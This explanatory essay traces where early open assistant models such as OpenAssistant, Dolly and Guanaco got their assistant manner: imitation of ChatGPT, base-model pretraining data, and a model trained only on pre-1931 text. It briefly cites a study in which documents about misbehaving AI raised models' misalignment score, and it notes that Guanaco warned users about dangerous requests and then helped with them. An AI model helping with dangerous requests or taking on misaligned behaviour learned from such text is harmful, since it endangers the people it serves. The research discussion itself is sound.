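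Volunteers could also imitate ChatGPT without pasting its text. OpenAssistant's rules describe an assistant that calls itself a language model, has no opinions by default, admits that it can be wrong and sends people to a professional. Anyone who had used ChatGPT that winter would recognize this description. Kilcher and colleagues reported a "high degree of consistency" between their trained models' outputs and the guidelines, so the rules probably shaped the models as intended.

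OpenAssistant models say that they have no personal opinions because people decided that the assistant should say so, and those people had ChatGPT as a famous example to follow. The behavior therefore doesn't show what language models naturally become. The same is true of the models' even-handed answers to political questions.

The volunteers didn't copy everything, though. If ChatGPT's refusals had dominated the data, Guanaco would probably have refused dangerous requests more often instead of warning the user and then helping.

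Databricks's dataset card also openly gives the aim as the "magical interactivity of ChatGPT", and most of the dataset's categories came from OpenAI. But categories such as summarization and brainstorming determine what people ask for much more than how the assistant answers. Employees received examples of typical prompts for each category but weren't told to write as a particular character, which is another reason to expect less of ChatGPT's manner in Dolly.

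This kind of imitation weakens any claim that two projects independently arrived at the same polite assistant, with the same disclaimers. It doesn't affect the evidence that human demonstrations can teach a base model to be helpful, since people wrote the demonstrations, wherever they got the idea.

### What the base models had already read

If a base model's training text includes chatbot replies, the model can learn to talk like an assistant before anyone fine-tunes it. The dates mostly rule this out for the models of early 2023, because their training text was generally collected before ChatGPT's release.

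| Base model | Training text | Text written after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The Pile, compiled in 2020 | None |
| LLaMA | Web crawls from 2017 to 2020, Wikipedia from mid-2022, and other sources | Almost certainly none |
| Falcon | Mostly RefinedWeb, with crawls up to early 2023 | At most about ten weeks' worth |

Pythia is the least likely to have learned from ChatGPT's output, because the Pile, its training data, was finished almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia sizes on the same data in the same order, according to *Pythia-12B-deduped*. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the dates for Meta's model. The risk for Falcon is small because any chatbot text from the winter of 2022–23 would be a tiny part of a web collection going back many years.

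The training data for all three still included many helpful answers written by people. For the smaller Falcon model, *Falcon-7B* lists 85 billion tokens of conversations from Reddit, StackOverflow and Hacker News, 6% of the total. Tuning could draw on what the models had learned from that kind of text without any contribution from OpenAI.

Some of the tendency to refuse requests also comes from text older than ChatGPT, presumably from the many people in it who say no. Pythia-12B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, refused some harmful requests without any tuning. Llama 2's base model also refused some requests in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, and Meta says the model's pretraining data stops in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release.

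Newer base models make much worse tests. Meta gives pretraining data cutoffs of March 2023 for the smaller Llama 3 and December 2023 for the larger one, and by then ChatGPT's replies were widespread on the web. Their share has kept growing. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite (2025) ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from a public web archive and classified about half of those published since late 2024 as mainly machine-written. The share in training text may not be half, because detectors make mistakes and developers filter web pages before training on them, but no developer can reliably remove all machine-written text.

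Even a perfect filter for web pages wouldn't make Nemotron-4 or Olmo 3 a clean test, because their developers added assistant text on purpose.

Text about AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents about how AI systems behave. More documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Pythia's training data, the Pile, predates ChatGPT, but it contains stories and essays about robots and computers, so Pythia still learned some expectations about AI.

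### An assistant built on text from before 1931

One way to avoid the problem is to train a new base model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford did this with the 13-billion-parameter model described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They used English text published before 1931, before anyone had used a chatbot or written about one.

At first, they also avoided modern demonstrations by taking requests and replies from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. A recipe, for example, can serve as the reply to a request for that dish. People wrote these books before ChatGPT existed, so no one could have pasted the text from ChatGPT or written it with ChatGPT in mind.

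To improve how the finished assistant followed instructions, the developers had Anthropic's Claude judge its answers and trained it to produce the ones Claude preferred. Human writing is therefore not the only source of its behavior. The developers acknowledge that this makes its behavior anachronistic, and a smaller version wrote in listicles afterward. A better test of human writing would stop training after the etiquette manuals and cookbooks, then give the model a harmless request, such as help with a letter of condolence, and a harmful one, such as help with a burglary.
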